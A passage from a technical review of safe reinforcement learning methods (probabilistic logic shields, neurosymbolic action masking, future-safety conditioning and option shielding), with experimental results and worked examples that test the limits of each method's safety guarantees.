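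Yang and colleagues also claim that PLPG converges to an optimal policy, given perfect safety information in all states. Under that condition the shield removes every unsafe action and the safety loss is always zero. The remaining update is an ordinary policy gradient, so the usual convergence theorem applies, though for neural policies such theorems generally guarantee only a local optimum. The claim does not cover the driving example, where the shield has only a probability of 0.8 instead of perfect information. It also does not limit the number of accidents during training.

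### Results in three simulated environments

The experiments used three environments, each in two versions. In Stars, an agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and must avoid stationary fires. Pacman replaces the fires with moving ghosts. In Car Racing, a car must complete a lap without driving onto the grass. Yang and colleagues compared PLPG with unshielded PPO, with a rejection-based shield called VSRL, and with ε-VSRL, a variant that lets any action through with a small probability ε. They trained each agent for 600,000 steps and repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

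The shielded agents had either perfect sensors or noisy ones. The noisy sensors were neural networks that Yang and colleagues trained beforehand on 2,000 or 3,000 images and then left unchanged. The noise was mild, since these sensors were more than 99 percent accurate on 100 test images. For VSRL and ε-VSRL, the researchers rounded the sensors' outputs to 0 or 1.

The table shows violations over all of training (lower is better), scaled to a range that Yang and colleagues fixed for each version.

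| Environment | PPO, no shield | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable actions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random action effects | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
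| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

With noisy sensors, the average violation score over the six versions was 0.78 for PPO, 0.55 for VSRL, 0.46 for ε-VSRL and 0.33 for PLPG. Yang and colleagues report that PLPG had 51.3, 24.5 and 13.5 percent fewer violations than PPO, VSRL and ε-VSRL respectively, but those figures are closer to differences between the scores than to relative reductions. PLPG also had a higher average reward score than PPO, 0.68 against 0.64. The comparison slightly favors PLPG and ε-VSRL, because Yang and colleagues chose the values of α and ε that gave the fewest violations in each version.

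The shielded gradient and the safety loss both helped reduce violations. In the easier Stars version with noisy sensors, PLPG had a violation score of 0.01. The score was 0.29 with only the shielded gradient and 0.47 with only the safety loss. When the safety loss was weighted too heavily (α = 5), the score rose to 0.50 and the agent earned little reward.

Perception was not the main source of the remaining violations, since PLPG did about as well with noisy sensors as with perfect ones. It almost eliminated violations only in the version where fires stay put and actions always have the intended effect, because checking the neighbouring cells is enough there. In Pacman with one ghost and perfect sensors, PLPG still had about 4,550 violations during training (a score of 0.65 on a range of 0 to 7,000), compared with about 6,440 for PPO. In Car Racing, the rules refer to grass beside the car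 and to the chosen action, but not to the car's speed. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors therefore miss its inertia. With these incomplete rules, the rejection-based shield led to more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors.

### A guarantee relative to the original policy

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original policy in every state, that is, P_π⁺(safe | s) ≥ P_π(safe | s). To see why, let X be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy. The original policy's safety is the mean of X, and the shielded policy's safety is the mean of X² divided by the mean of X. The difference is the variance of X divided by its mean, which cannot be negative. The result holds from the first step of training, for any policy that has some chance of a safe action.

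The same calculation shows that the shield has no effect when all actions are equally dangerous. The variance is then zero, so the policy does not change, whether each action is safe with probability 0.99 or 0.01. The theorem puts no upper limit on the remaining risk.

For example, if two equally likely actions have safety 0.99 and 0.28, the original policy is safe with probability 0.635. Reweighting lowers the probability of the dangerous action from 0.5 to 0.22 and raises the policy's safety to about 0.83. Over ten independent steps of this kind, the whole run is safe with probability 0.83 to the power ten, or about 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the original policy and 0.90 for a policy that always takes the safer action.

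*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) extends the method to several agents and describes its guarantee in similar terms. The shielded agents are guaranteed to be safer in expectation than their unshielded policies would be, but not to be safe at each step. In one experiment, two agents on a grid had to hunt a stag together, and "safe" meant following a rule to cooperate. Under the stricter of two shields, the average safety per step was 0.95, as calculated by the shield's own program. The paper also shows that the shield can force a single action in each state if its program gives all the other actions a safety of exactly zero.

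The guarantee also depends on the shield's estimates. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, but the neural predicate assigns it a probability of only 0.05. The program then computes a safety of 0.955 for acceleration, while the true value under the crash rule is 0.1. If the program rates the other actions as less safe, reweighting makes acceleration more likely, and the policy becomes more dangerous even though its computed safety rises.

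Even with perfect perception, a policy that is safer at each step can be more dangerous over a run. Suppose action A causes an accident with probability 0.1 and is otherwise harmless, while action B never causes an immediate accident but always leads to one later. An agent that chooses each with probability 0.5 completes the run safely with probability 0.45. One-step rules give A a safety of 0.9 and B a safety of 1, so the shield shifts some probability from A to B, and the chance of a safe run falls to about 0.43.

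The car on the small grid runs into the same difficulty. While the light is green, every action has a safety of 1, so the shield changes nothing and the car may accelerate until it can no longer stop in time. If the light then turns red, the car soon reaches a state where every action takes it over the line. Every action there has a safety of zero, so the reweighting formula divides zero by zero. If the neural predicate instead gives red a probability of 0.97, each action has a safety of 0.03, and the shield again leaves the policy unchanged.

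The shield has to stay on after training, as with classical shields. PLPG trains the original policy only to perform well with the shield, so that policy may be unsafe without it.

### The cost of looking further ahead

In principle, the rules can cover several steps. To check each later action, the program must first derive where everything will be after the previous one, so it needs rules about movement as well as danger. Yang and colleagues' Pacman results in the table above come from a shield that looks two steps ahead. The shield had no model of how the ghosts choose their moves, so its program assumes that a ghost can move to any neighbouring cell and that the agent stands still after its first action. The assumption about the ghosts is cautious, but the one about the agent is crude because the agent could often dodge.

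They then varied the number of steps in Pacman:

| Steps covered | Sensors needed | Size of the circuit | Time to compile (seconds) | Time to evaluate (seconds) | Violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Two | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Three | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Four | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | not reported |

Looking further ahead clearly made the agent safer, and its rewards rose slightly too. But on that hardware, only the two-step version would run fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second, and two steps would cover only 0.2 seconds of driving. Faster computers would not add many steps, since the fourth step alone multiplied the evaluation time by about 40.

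The growth has a theoretical explanation. Computing the probability of "safe" is a case of weighted model counting, which means adding up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that satisfy a formula. Forty yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations. If the rules have a convenient structure, compiling them into a circuit can avoid listing every combination. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but the circuit can become enormous. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) explains that weighted model counting is #P-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time.

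Maene and colleagues show that the gradients needed for training are just as hard to compute exactly. Even approximation with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard in general. If we sample combinations at random and count how many satisfy the formula, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the probability being estimated, so an accident with probability 0.001 needs about a hundred times as many samples as one with probability 0.1. Sampling becomes easier once the neural predicates are confident, but in the worst case almost all of them have to be confident and correct. These are worst-case results, and some programs with many facts still compile to small circuits.

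Sequences are also difficult in practice. De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2024) write in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* that purely exact methods do not scale to non-trivial time horizons, and they use approximate inference to condition on safety over a whole horizon. Ascari and colleagues keep the one-step program and learn the safety of longer behaviours from experience.

### Learning the symbols for an action mask

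Yang and colleagues trained their sensors in advance on labelled images. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) let the agent learn to recognise the symbols while it learns the task. The designer supplies a precondition for each action and a set of constraints on what can be true at the same time. In Sudoku, for example, the precondition for entering a 1 is that the row and column have no 1 yet, and one constraint is that a cell cannot hold two numbers. The agent receives no labels for individual cells, only a signal of whether each transition broke a constraint.

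A circuit built from the constraints gives probability zero to every impossible board, and a neural network sets the probabilities of the remaining boards from the image. The agent then takes the most probable board and removes every action whose precondition fails on it. This is a hard mask, whereas Yang and colleagues' shield only lowers an action's probability.

Han and colleagues counted an episode as a violation if any action in it broke a rule, so their figures cover whole runs. On 5 by 5 Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, their method violated a rule in 2.5 percent of episodes, compared with 53.7 percent for PLPG and 100 percent for PPO. In placing ten queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, the rate was 1.5 percent, compared with 98.2 percent for PLPG. The constraints seem to matter a good deal for this result, because performance became highly unstable when Han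 and colleagues replaced the circuit with an ordinary neural network.

These are measured rates without a proven bound. The violation rate was higher early in training, when the network could not yet read the board, and the agent needs some violations to learn from. Choosing the most probable board also discards uncertainty. If the network assigns probability 0.6 to a cell being empty and 0.4 to it containing a 3, the mask treats the cell as empty. That may be acceptable for clear digits, but a car should not act as if the road is clear when the probability that a pedestrian is present is 0.4.

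The mask checks only the next action. For example, an agent may have to place four queens on a 4 by 4 board so that none attacks another. Placing the first queen in a corner satisfies every precondition, so the mask allows it, but no solution has a queen in a corner. The agent has to learn from rewards to avoid that move. Preconditions written in temporal logic could refer to more than the current state, but Han and colleagues leave these to future work.

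### Where to enforce a precondition

Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026), in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, also work with preconditions but ask when the agent should apply them. A "verifier" applies them only after training, while an "enforcer" applies them both during and after training. A "learner" trains part of the network to imitate them, with no external check afterwards. The preconditions cover only actions that change the world, such as picking up a key or closing a gripper, and leave movement to the policy.

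The following figures measure task success, not safety. In a maze with a locked door and a hidden key, PPO with an exploration bonus succeeded in 88.8 percent of episodes. The verifier raised this to 90.0 percent, the learner to 93.8 and the enforcer to 98.2. Results varied widely between runs for the verifier and the learner, so only the enforcer's advantage looks clear. When a robot arm had to grasp a block, all versions reached about 97 percent, but the enforcer and the learner reached that rate in about 100,000 steps instead of 250,000.

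Oswald and colleagues claim that the verifier and the enforcer guarantee that the agent never carries out a covered action unless its precondition holds, provided that the preconditions are valid and the system reads the relevant facts correctly. The enforcer's guarantee also applies during training. The learner has no guarantee because its network may depart from the rules. Misread facts are more serious here than in an ordinary shield because the verifier and the enforcer also trigger an action themselves when its precondition holds, so an error can make the robot act when the policy had not proposed anything.

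Under those assumptions, this guarantee covers a run of any length, even though each check concerns a single action. The agent can always obey the rule "Never close the gripper unless it is at the block" by not closing the gripper, so no earlier choice can force the agent to break it. The traffic light rule is different, because a moving car cannot always stop in time. For a rule like that, the precondition for accelerating would have to include the braking distance, which someone would have to work out from a model of the car.

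## Neurosymbolic Markov models: conditioning actions on future safety

An agent with a model of its environment could work out where each action may lead. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees* (De Smet, Venturato et al., 2024) proposes giving a reinforcement learning agent a neurosymbolic Markov model, which uses rules and neural networks to predict symbolic facts over several steps. The agent would choose each action conditioned on staying safe from now until a chosen horizon. The proposal first appeared as a short conference abstract, and a 2025 workshop version added details of the calculation.

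### A game level that needs foresight

Their example is a level in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small levels of the computer game NetHack. The agent is in a room with two monsters and has to reach a staircase. Its best strategy is to take the key and wait until both monsters come close, which lures them away from the staircase. It can then run through the corridor, open the door and reach the staircase before the monsters catch up.

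A one-step check cannot find this plan. For example, an agent that goes to the door without the key may be safe at every step until the monsters trap it there.

De Smet and colleagues illustrate the effect they want with a policy that moves up with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.2, although there is probably a monster in both directions. Conditioning on future safety changes these probabilities to 0.1 for up and 0.7 for right. For this change, staying safe would have to be 21 times as likely under the model after a first move right as after a first move up. The numbers are only illustrative, since the proposal contains no experiment.

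Safety alone would not make the agent fetch the key, because hiding in a corner might be just as safe. The incentive must come from the reward for reaching the staircase. De Smet and colleagues leave the effect of conditioning on rewards to future work.

### From one step to a horizon

The calculation has the same form as the one-step reweighting in probabilistic logic shields, but it uses the probability of staying safe at every step from now (t) until the horizon (T):

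π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe from t to T | s, a) / P(safe from t to T | s).

The car on the small grid shows the difference. It has speed 2, five free cells and a green light, and its policy accelerates, holds its speed or brakes with probability 1/3 each. Suppose the light turns red after this step with probability 0.2 and then stays red. Suppose also that from the next step on, the policy brakes on red and holds its speed on green. If the car accelerates now and the light turns red, it crosses the line in the third step.

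Neither a one-step shield nor conditioning on two steps changes this policy. With a horizon of three steps, accelerating is safe with probability 0.8 and the other actions are safe with probability 1. The probability of accelerating then falls from 0.33 to 0.8/2.8, or about 0.29, and the risk of crossing on red falls from 0.067 to 0.057. Conditioning therefore reduces the risk only slightly, whereas a classical shield would block the acceleration.

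### A Markov model with neural and symbolic parts

De Smet and colleagues describe the underlying model in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*. It extends the hidden Markov model, in which a state changes from step to step and the observer gets only indirect evidence of it. Here the state at step t has a neural part Nₜ, such as an image, and a symbolic part Sₜ, such as the positions of the agent and the monsters. The evidence at that step is Zₜ. The probability of a whole sequence is a product:

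p(N, S, Z) = p(N₀) p(S₀ | N₀) p(Z₀ | S₀) · Π p(Nₜ₊₁) p(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Nₜ₊₁) p(Zₜ₊₁ | Sₜ₊₁), multiplied over all steps t.

The symbols at each step depend only on the previous step's symbols and the current step's neural part. The software can therefore work through the sequence one step at a time, without building one enormous distribution over the symbols of all steps.

Besides reading images, a neural network in this model can replace a transition rule when the designer doesn't know how part of the environment behaves. In one experiment, the rules cover permitted moves and damage but not how the monsters behave. A small network predicts which of eight directions a monster will take, and the rules calculate its new position. The model also learns how often an attack succeeds.

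The model treats safety as evidence. In one example program, a rule defines "safe" as the monster being more than two units from the player, and another line declares "safe" to be true at every step up to the horizon. The software handles this declaration like a sensor reading, even though the steps are in the future.

That is harmless for choosing an action, but it can make the agent look safer than it is, because conditioning removes all accidents from the model, including those the agent cannot prevent. If a monster hits with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, the conditioned model keeps only the runs in which the monster misses. The agent is then safe with probability 1 in the model, although the monster still hits half the time in the game.

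Beliefs about the present can become too optimistic in the same way. Suppose a monster is behind a door with probability 0.5, opening the door is fatal if the monster is there, and the policy opens the door with probability 0.5. Conditioning on safety correctly lowers the probability of opening to 1/3. But it also lowers the probability of a monster to 1/3, even though the agent has learned nothing about what is behind the door. The agent therefore has to estimate its current state from real observations only.

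### Combining sampling with exact calculation

Exact inference would have to track every combination of positions at every step. A particle filter instead tracks a limited number of sampled states, called particles. The standard version moves each particle forward at random, weights it by how well it fits the next piece of evidence, and draws a new set of particles according to these weights. This last step, called resampling, concentrates the particles on plausible states, but it isn't differentiable, so it interferes with training the neural networks.

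De Smet and colleagues use a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which replaces some of the sampling with exact calculation. For each particle, the filter computes the exact distribution of the next state given that particle and the next piece of evidence, then draws the next particle from that distribution. If the evidence is "safe", no particle moves into an unsafe state. Variables with infinitely many possible values, such as continuous positions, still need ordinary sampling.

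In the doctoral thesis *Relational Neurosymbolic Sequential Reasoning*, Venturato (2025) calculates that the computation for an exact step grows with the square of the number of states, but only in proportion to the number of states when the number of particles is fixed. For example, an agent and two monsters on a 10 by 10 grid have a million combinations of positions. An exact step would involve up to a trillion pairs of combinations, while a step with 20 particles would involve about 20 million.

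The method also splits the state into groups of variables that are independent given the evidence and handles each group separately. This probably helps less when the evidence is safety, because knowing that no monster has reached the agent makes all three positions dependent on one another.

Each particle should also be weighted by the probability that its next step is safe. The filter's main formula in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* omits this factor. Venturato restores it and notes that the exact calculation produces it anyway. The factor is essential for a safety policy because it lets later danger influence the first action. Without it, the first actions in the sampled runs would follow the one-step shielded policy. Over a long horizon, though, a few particles can end up with nearly all the weight, which resampling is meant to prevent.

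### Tests on game sequences

De Smet and colleagues tested the model on two tasks with MiniHack sequences, training on 5,000 sequences and repeating each experiment five times. In the first task, an agent takes random steps on an empty grid, and the model has to generate images of the agent's path from a list of moves. A separate classifier then checks whether the agent appears in the right cell.

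On a 5 by 5 grid, this reconstruction accuracy was 97.2 percent for the neurosymbolic model and 91.4 percent for a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. On a 10 by 10 grid, the neurosymbolic model reached 89.6 percent and the transformer 30.6 percent. A version of the Markov model that replaced the rules with neural networks reached 1.5 percent on the larger grid. The transformer's images had a smaller average pixel error there, but an image can have almost every pixel right and still show the agent in the wrong cell.

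The neurosymbolic model had the rules of movement built in, whereas the other two had to learn them. The result therefore shows how much correct rules help, but it provides little evidence about environments whose rules nobody knows.

The model was also fast enough to train on sequences, processing a batch in about a quarter of a second, including the gradient calculation. VAEL, an earlier neurosymbolic system for generating images, could not finish a single sequence of length 10 within six hours, even on a 3 by 3 grid.

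One demonstration comes close to imposing a safety constraint. After training, De Smet and colleagues prohibited the area to the right of the starting position. When the list of moves would have taken the agent into that area, the generated agent stayed where it was and then followed the remaining moves. But the model satisfied the constraint by changing the outcome of a move, while an agent in a real environment cannot change outcomes this way and has to choose a different move.

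In the second task, monsters attack the agent, and the model classifies whether the agent dies during the sequence. The model receives the agent's starting position and moves, and during training it also receives information on when a monster hits. All models were trained on 10 by 10 grids with one monster and 10 steps, and the other settings tested generalisation. The table gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on fatal and on non-fatal sequences, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

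| Grid, steps, monsters | Sequences in which the agent dies | Transformer | Markov model without rules | Neurosymbolic Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, 10, 1 (as in training) | 17.2% | 75.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% |
| 10 × 10, 10, 2 | 60.9% | 68.6% | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| 10 × 10, 20, 1 | 89.0% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 67.7% |
| 10 × 10, 20, 2 | 99.0% | 16.1% | 49.3% | 57.5% |
| 15 × 15, 10, 1 | 9.9% | 78.5% | not applicable | 57.2% |
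| 15 × 15, 10, 2 | 32.1% | 67.9% | not applicable | 75.6% |
| 15 × 15, 20, 1 | 75.1% | 50.5% | not applicable | 71.9% |
| 15 × 15, 20, 2 | 96.7% | 41.5% | not applicable | 77.1% |

The neurosymbolic model generalised better than the transformer to longer sequences and a second monster. The transformer did better on both grids with 10 steps and one monster, where deaths were rarest. This result matters for safety because a useful agent should rarely be in mortal danger. On the larger of these grids, the neurosymbolic model's F1 score was only 0.15, against 0.57 for the transformer. F1 combines the share of predicted deaths that are real with the share of real deaths that are predicted. The neurosymbolic model's best F1 score, 0.99, comes from the setting where 99 percent of sequences are fatal, and a program that always predicts death would score about the same there.

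None of these experiments tests the safety of a learning agent. The moves were fixed in advance in both tasks, so the model never chose an action.

### Is a longer horizon always safer?

De Smet and colleagues express the goal of their proposal as a chain of inequalities:

P_π⁺(safe from t to T) ≥ P_π⁺(safe at t) ≥ P_π(safe from t to T).

If π⁺ is the same policy throughout the inequality, the left half is reversed. Every run that is safe from t to T is also safe at t, so the probability of being safe from t to T can at most equal the probability of being safe at t. The accompanying text makes clear that, for any horizon, the new policy is meant to be safer than the one-step shielded policy, which is meant to be safer than the unshielded one. The inequality must therefore compare three different policies over the same steps.

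Neither half of that claim is true in general. A one-step shield can be worse than no shield, as in the earlier example where it lowered the safety of a run from 0.45 to about 0.43. Conditioning on the whole horizon can also be worse than a one-step shield, as another small example with illustrative numbers shows.

The agent first chooses between actions A and B with probability 0.5 each, and neither causes an immediate accident. After A, it can choose a safe action or a fatal one, and the original policy chooses the fatal one 90 percent of the time. After B, there is an accident with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does.

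Without a shield, the run is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30. A one-step shield doesn't affect the first choice, because A and B are both safe at that step. After A, it removes the fatal action, so the run is safe with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Suppose the agent instead conditions each choice on the whole future under the original policy. The probability of staying safe under that policy is 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B, so the probability of choosing A falls to 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. After A, conditioning removes the fatal action, just as the one-step shield does. The run is then safe with probability 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0.5 = 7/12, or about 0.58. The agent is less safe with the longer horizon than with the one-step shield because it avoids A over a mistake it would no longer make.

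Such a policy could easily arise in practice, because training with a shield can leave the underlying policy unsafe. If the model predicts the future from that policy, its predictions will include accidents that the shield would prevent.

Conditioning does provide a weaker guarantee. If the model is correct, the probabilities are exact, and the horizon ends at a fixed step T, the run up to T is at least as safe as it would be under the original policy. The proof applies the variance argument behind the one-step guarantee backwards from the last step. The guarantee holds during and after training, provided the policy does not change during the run and has some chance of staying safe. However, it doesn't limit the remaining risk or cover anything after T, so a car about to cross the line at step T + 1 still counts as safe.

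### Judging the future by the policy the agent will follow

The mistake in the example disappears if the calculation evaluates each action on the assumption that the shield will still be active afterwards. Let V(s′) be the probability of staying safe until the horizon from state s′ under the shielded policy. The safety of an action is then

Q(s, a) = P(safe now | s, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

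The next-state probabilities here assume that the current step was safe. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by Q and rescales the results. The calculation has to start at the last step, where nothing follows, and work backwards. In the example, A now has a safety of 1 and B has 0.5, so the agent chooses A with probability 2/3 and the run is safe with probability 5/6.

| Method | Probability of choosing A | Probability of a safe run |
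|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Conditioning on futures under the original policy | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| One-step shield | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Conditioning on futures under the shielded policy | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Safest possible policy | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even this version is not always safer than a one-step shield. Suppose two actions, C and D, are equally likely before reweighting. C is safe now but leads to an unavoidable later risk of 0.5, while D is safe now with probability 0.1 and has no later risk. The whole run is therefore safe with probability 0.5 after C and 0.1 after D. A one-step shield makes C much more likely than D, and the run is safe with probability 0.46. Reweighting by the safety of the whole run increases the probability of C by less, so the run is safe with probability 0.43.

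De Smet and colleagues want a policy that is at least as safe as the one-step shield over the whole horizon. The calculation gives one if it starts from the one-step shielded policy instead of the original policy and reweights it by Q. In the example with C and D, the run is then safe with probability 0.49. The proof is the same as for the weaker guarantee, apart from the change of starting policy, and it again requires exact probabilities and a correct model.

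The repair requires more computation. The software can no longer sample futures from the original policy and count the safe ones, because each choice in those futures now depends on its own future. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are almost ten million action sequences. The software could also repeat the simpler method, starting each time from the policy produced by the previous round. In the example with A and B, this raises the safety of the run from 0.58 to 0.64, 0.72 and 0.81, so it takes three repetitions to become safer than the one-step shield.

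### Unbiased estimates and certified bounds

De Smet and colleagues argue that their method scales because it replaces exact inference with unbiased approximate inference. Unbiased estimates average out to the true value over many repetitions, but any single estimate can be far off, and an agent has to act on the one it has at the time.

Suppose an action leads to an accident with probability 0.01 and the agent samples 20 futures. With probability 0.82, none of them contains an accident, so the agent estimates a risk of zero. A certified bound would account for this possibility. After 20 safe samples, the upper bound on the risk would be about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Certifying a risk below 1 percent at the same confidence would take 299 samples, all of them safe. A Rao-Blackwellised filter usually needs fewer samples than simple sampling to reach the same accuracy, but does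 not calculate such a bound.

The shielded policy may also be biased even when the estimates used to compute it are unbiased, because the formula divides by the estimated safety of the current policy. If that estimate is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, it averages 0.5, but its reciprocal averages about 2.08 instead of 2.

Even a certified bound would apply only to the futures that the model predicts. If a neural network has to learn how the monsters move, its predictions will be poor at first, and the agent has to meet monsters to improve them. De Smet and colleagues say that their framework would provide safety guarantees throughout training, but this would require a correct model of the monsters, or at least a limit on its error, before training starts.

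### Later work

By the end of 2025, nobody in the group had published a test of the proposal. Venturato's thesis, from that December, repeats the chain of inequalities and still lists an empirical test as future work. Its own reinforcement learning experiments use one-step shields in four MiniHack levels. With perfect sensors and predictable movement, the shielded agent never died in a level with a lava cliff or in one with a chasing monster. It learned the best policy in 10,000 steps in the first level and 100,000 in the second, compared with 500,000 and a million for an unshielded agent. On a slippery floor with lava, the shield reduced deaths by a factor of ten to about a hundred, but did not prevent them all. A fair test of multi-step conditioning would need a level like the one with the key and two monsters, where one-step safety is not enough.

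Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, tested part of the model independently. They gave it images from two grid games, the complete rules, and a few yes-or-no labels for each sequence, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. It learned to recognise only some of the objects, and errors in reading the first image carried over into its predictions for later steps. De Smet and colleagues had set an easier task, in which the image model learned with the agent's final position as a label. Still, such errors matter for safety, because a model that misses a patch of lava in the first image will predict a safe crossing even if its rules are accurate.

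Andreoni and colleagues compared the model only on object recognition, because it has no planning procedure. Their own model does plan, and lava ends the episode under its rules, so any plan that reaches the goal in the model also avoids lava there. In a level where a door opens and closes at every step and can crush the agent, it solved 94.9 percent of test cases with plans of up to 40 actions, made from only the first image. They had trained it on a level with an ordinary door and replaced only the rules. However, their method assumes complete rules, no randomness and a full view of the level, so it avoids most of the uncertainty that the 2024 proposal was meant to handle.

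De Raedt and Marra, who co-wrote the proposal, have since worked with Ascari and colleagues on a shield that needs no model of the environment's dynamics. The group has tested it on agents during training.

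## Probabilistic option shielding: learning how safe a multi-step behaviour is

Ascari and colleagues developed probabilistic option shielding, which applies the reweighting formula of Yang and colleagues to behaviours such as "drive to the next intersection" instead of single actions such as "move one cell up". The shield keeps the one-step rules, and the agent learns from experience how safe each longer behaviour is.

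### Options and their safety

An option is a multi-step behaviour defined by a set of states where the agent may start it, a policy πₒ that chooses actions while it runs, and a probability βₒ(s) of stopping on arrival in state s. A separate policy, Π, chooses among the options. The chosen option controls the agent until it stops, and then Π chooses again.

The one-step program already gives the probability P(safe | s, a) that an action is safe. Ascari and colleagues define the safety of an option as the product of these probabilities over all its steps, averaged over the different ways the option could run:

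P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … · P(safe | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ].

Here s₀ = s is the starting state and T is the number of steps, which can vary. If an option lasts one step, its safety is the safety of its single action, so the one-step shield is a special case.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the steps as independent, which can make the result too high or too low. If a pedestrian is standing in one of two cells, each with probability 0.5, and the option drives through both, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The true probability of safety is 0, because the car is certain to hit the pedestrian. If instead the option drives through a stretch of five cells that has a 0.1 probability of being closed to traffic, the product is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The true probability of safety is 0.9, because the cells are either all open or all closed.

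### Calculating the safety step by step

The product can be written as a recursion, in which the safety of an option depends on its first action and on the safety of whatever remains:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · (βₒ(s′) + (1 − βₒ(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o)) ].

If the option stops in the next state s′, the product has no further factor. If it continues, the remaining factor is the safety of the same option from s′.

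Suppose an option always lasts two steps. The first is safe with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.90. At the second step, the option's remaining safety is 0.90 because it ends there. At the first step, it is certain to continue, so its safety is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If it instead stopped after the first step half the time, its safety from the first step would be 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90), or about 0.90.

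The recursion can also start from a guess, such as 0.5 for both steps. Applying the formula once gives 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 for the first step and the correct 0.90 for the second. Applying it again gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 for the first step, and further rounds change nothing. Any other starting guess leads to the same result.

Ascari and colleagues prove this in general when the set of states is finite and options never run for more than N steps. The recursion then has exactly one solution, and applying it repeatedly reaches that solution after at most N rounds. The proof compares the results of starting from two different guesses. After k rounds, they differ by at most the original difference multiplied by the highest probability, over all starting states, that the option is still running after k steps. After N steps that probability is zero, so the result no longer depends on the initial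 guess.

The theorem therefore shows that option safety is well defined and computable if the transition probabilities are known. It does not show that a neural network trained on samples will learn the right value, and it does not bound the risk of a run.

### Learning from experience

Without a transition model, the agent cannot calculate the average over next states, but it can estimate that average from the states it observes, which occur with the right frequencies. The method does this with a safety critic, a table or neural network that estimates the safety of each option in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves the critic's old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the safety of the action just taken multiplied by the critic's current estimate for the rest of the option. This is temporal-difference learning, the standard technique for estimating future rewards,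 applied to safety.

In the two-step example, suppose both estimates start at 0.5 and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target. The first time the agent completes the second step, the target is 0.90 and the estimate rises to 0.54. The next time it takes the first step, the target is 0.95 × 0.54, or about 0.51. Information about later danger thus moves backwards through the option over many runs. The one-step shield computes the safety of each action anyway, so the critic needs no extra logical inference.

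The value the critic must learn does not depend on Π. Once an option is running, only its own policy and the environment affect what happens, so Π determines how often the agent tries each option but not how safe the option is. The agent can therefore collect data with any Π, even a random one, and train the critic before it starts learning the task. It can also train the critic online, during task learning.

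### Earlier safety critics

Earlier critics had a target that changed with the agent's policy. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduced SQRL, whose critic estimates the probability that the agent will fail at some point after taking an action. This probability depends on what the agent does afterwards, so even a careful action can look dangerous if, in the training data, an early, reckless policy chose the actions that followed it. SQRL therefore trains the critic on data from policies that the critic itself already constrains.

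SQRL also discounts later failures, so its estimate is not an actual probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, an accident that is certain to happen in 20 steps would count as a risk of about 0.12. The agent avoids actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, so a threshold of 0.2 would allow an action that leads to this accident. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared SQRL's critic with the true safe states in a simple control problem. The critic identified most of them, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Option safety needs neither a discount factor nor a threshold.

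In SQRL, the agent trains first in an environment where failures are acceptable and then learns a more dangerous task under the critic's control. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell in about 5 percent of attempts, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the risk stays below the threshold throughout the second phase if the critic is exact and the earlier data cover every state and action the agent will meet. They say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments.

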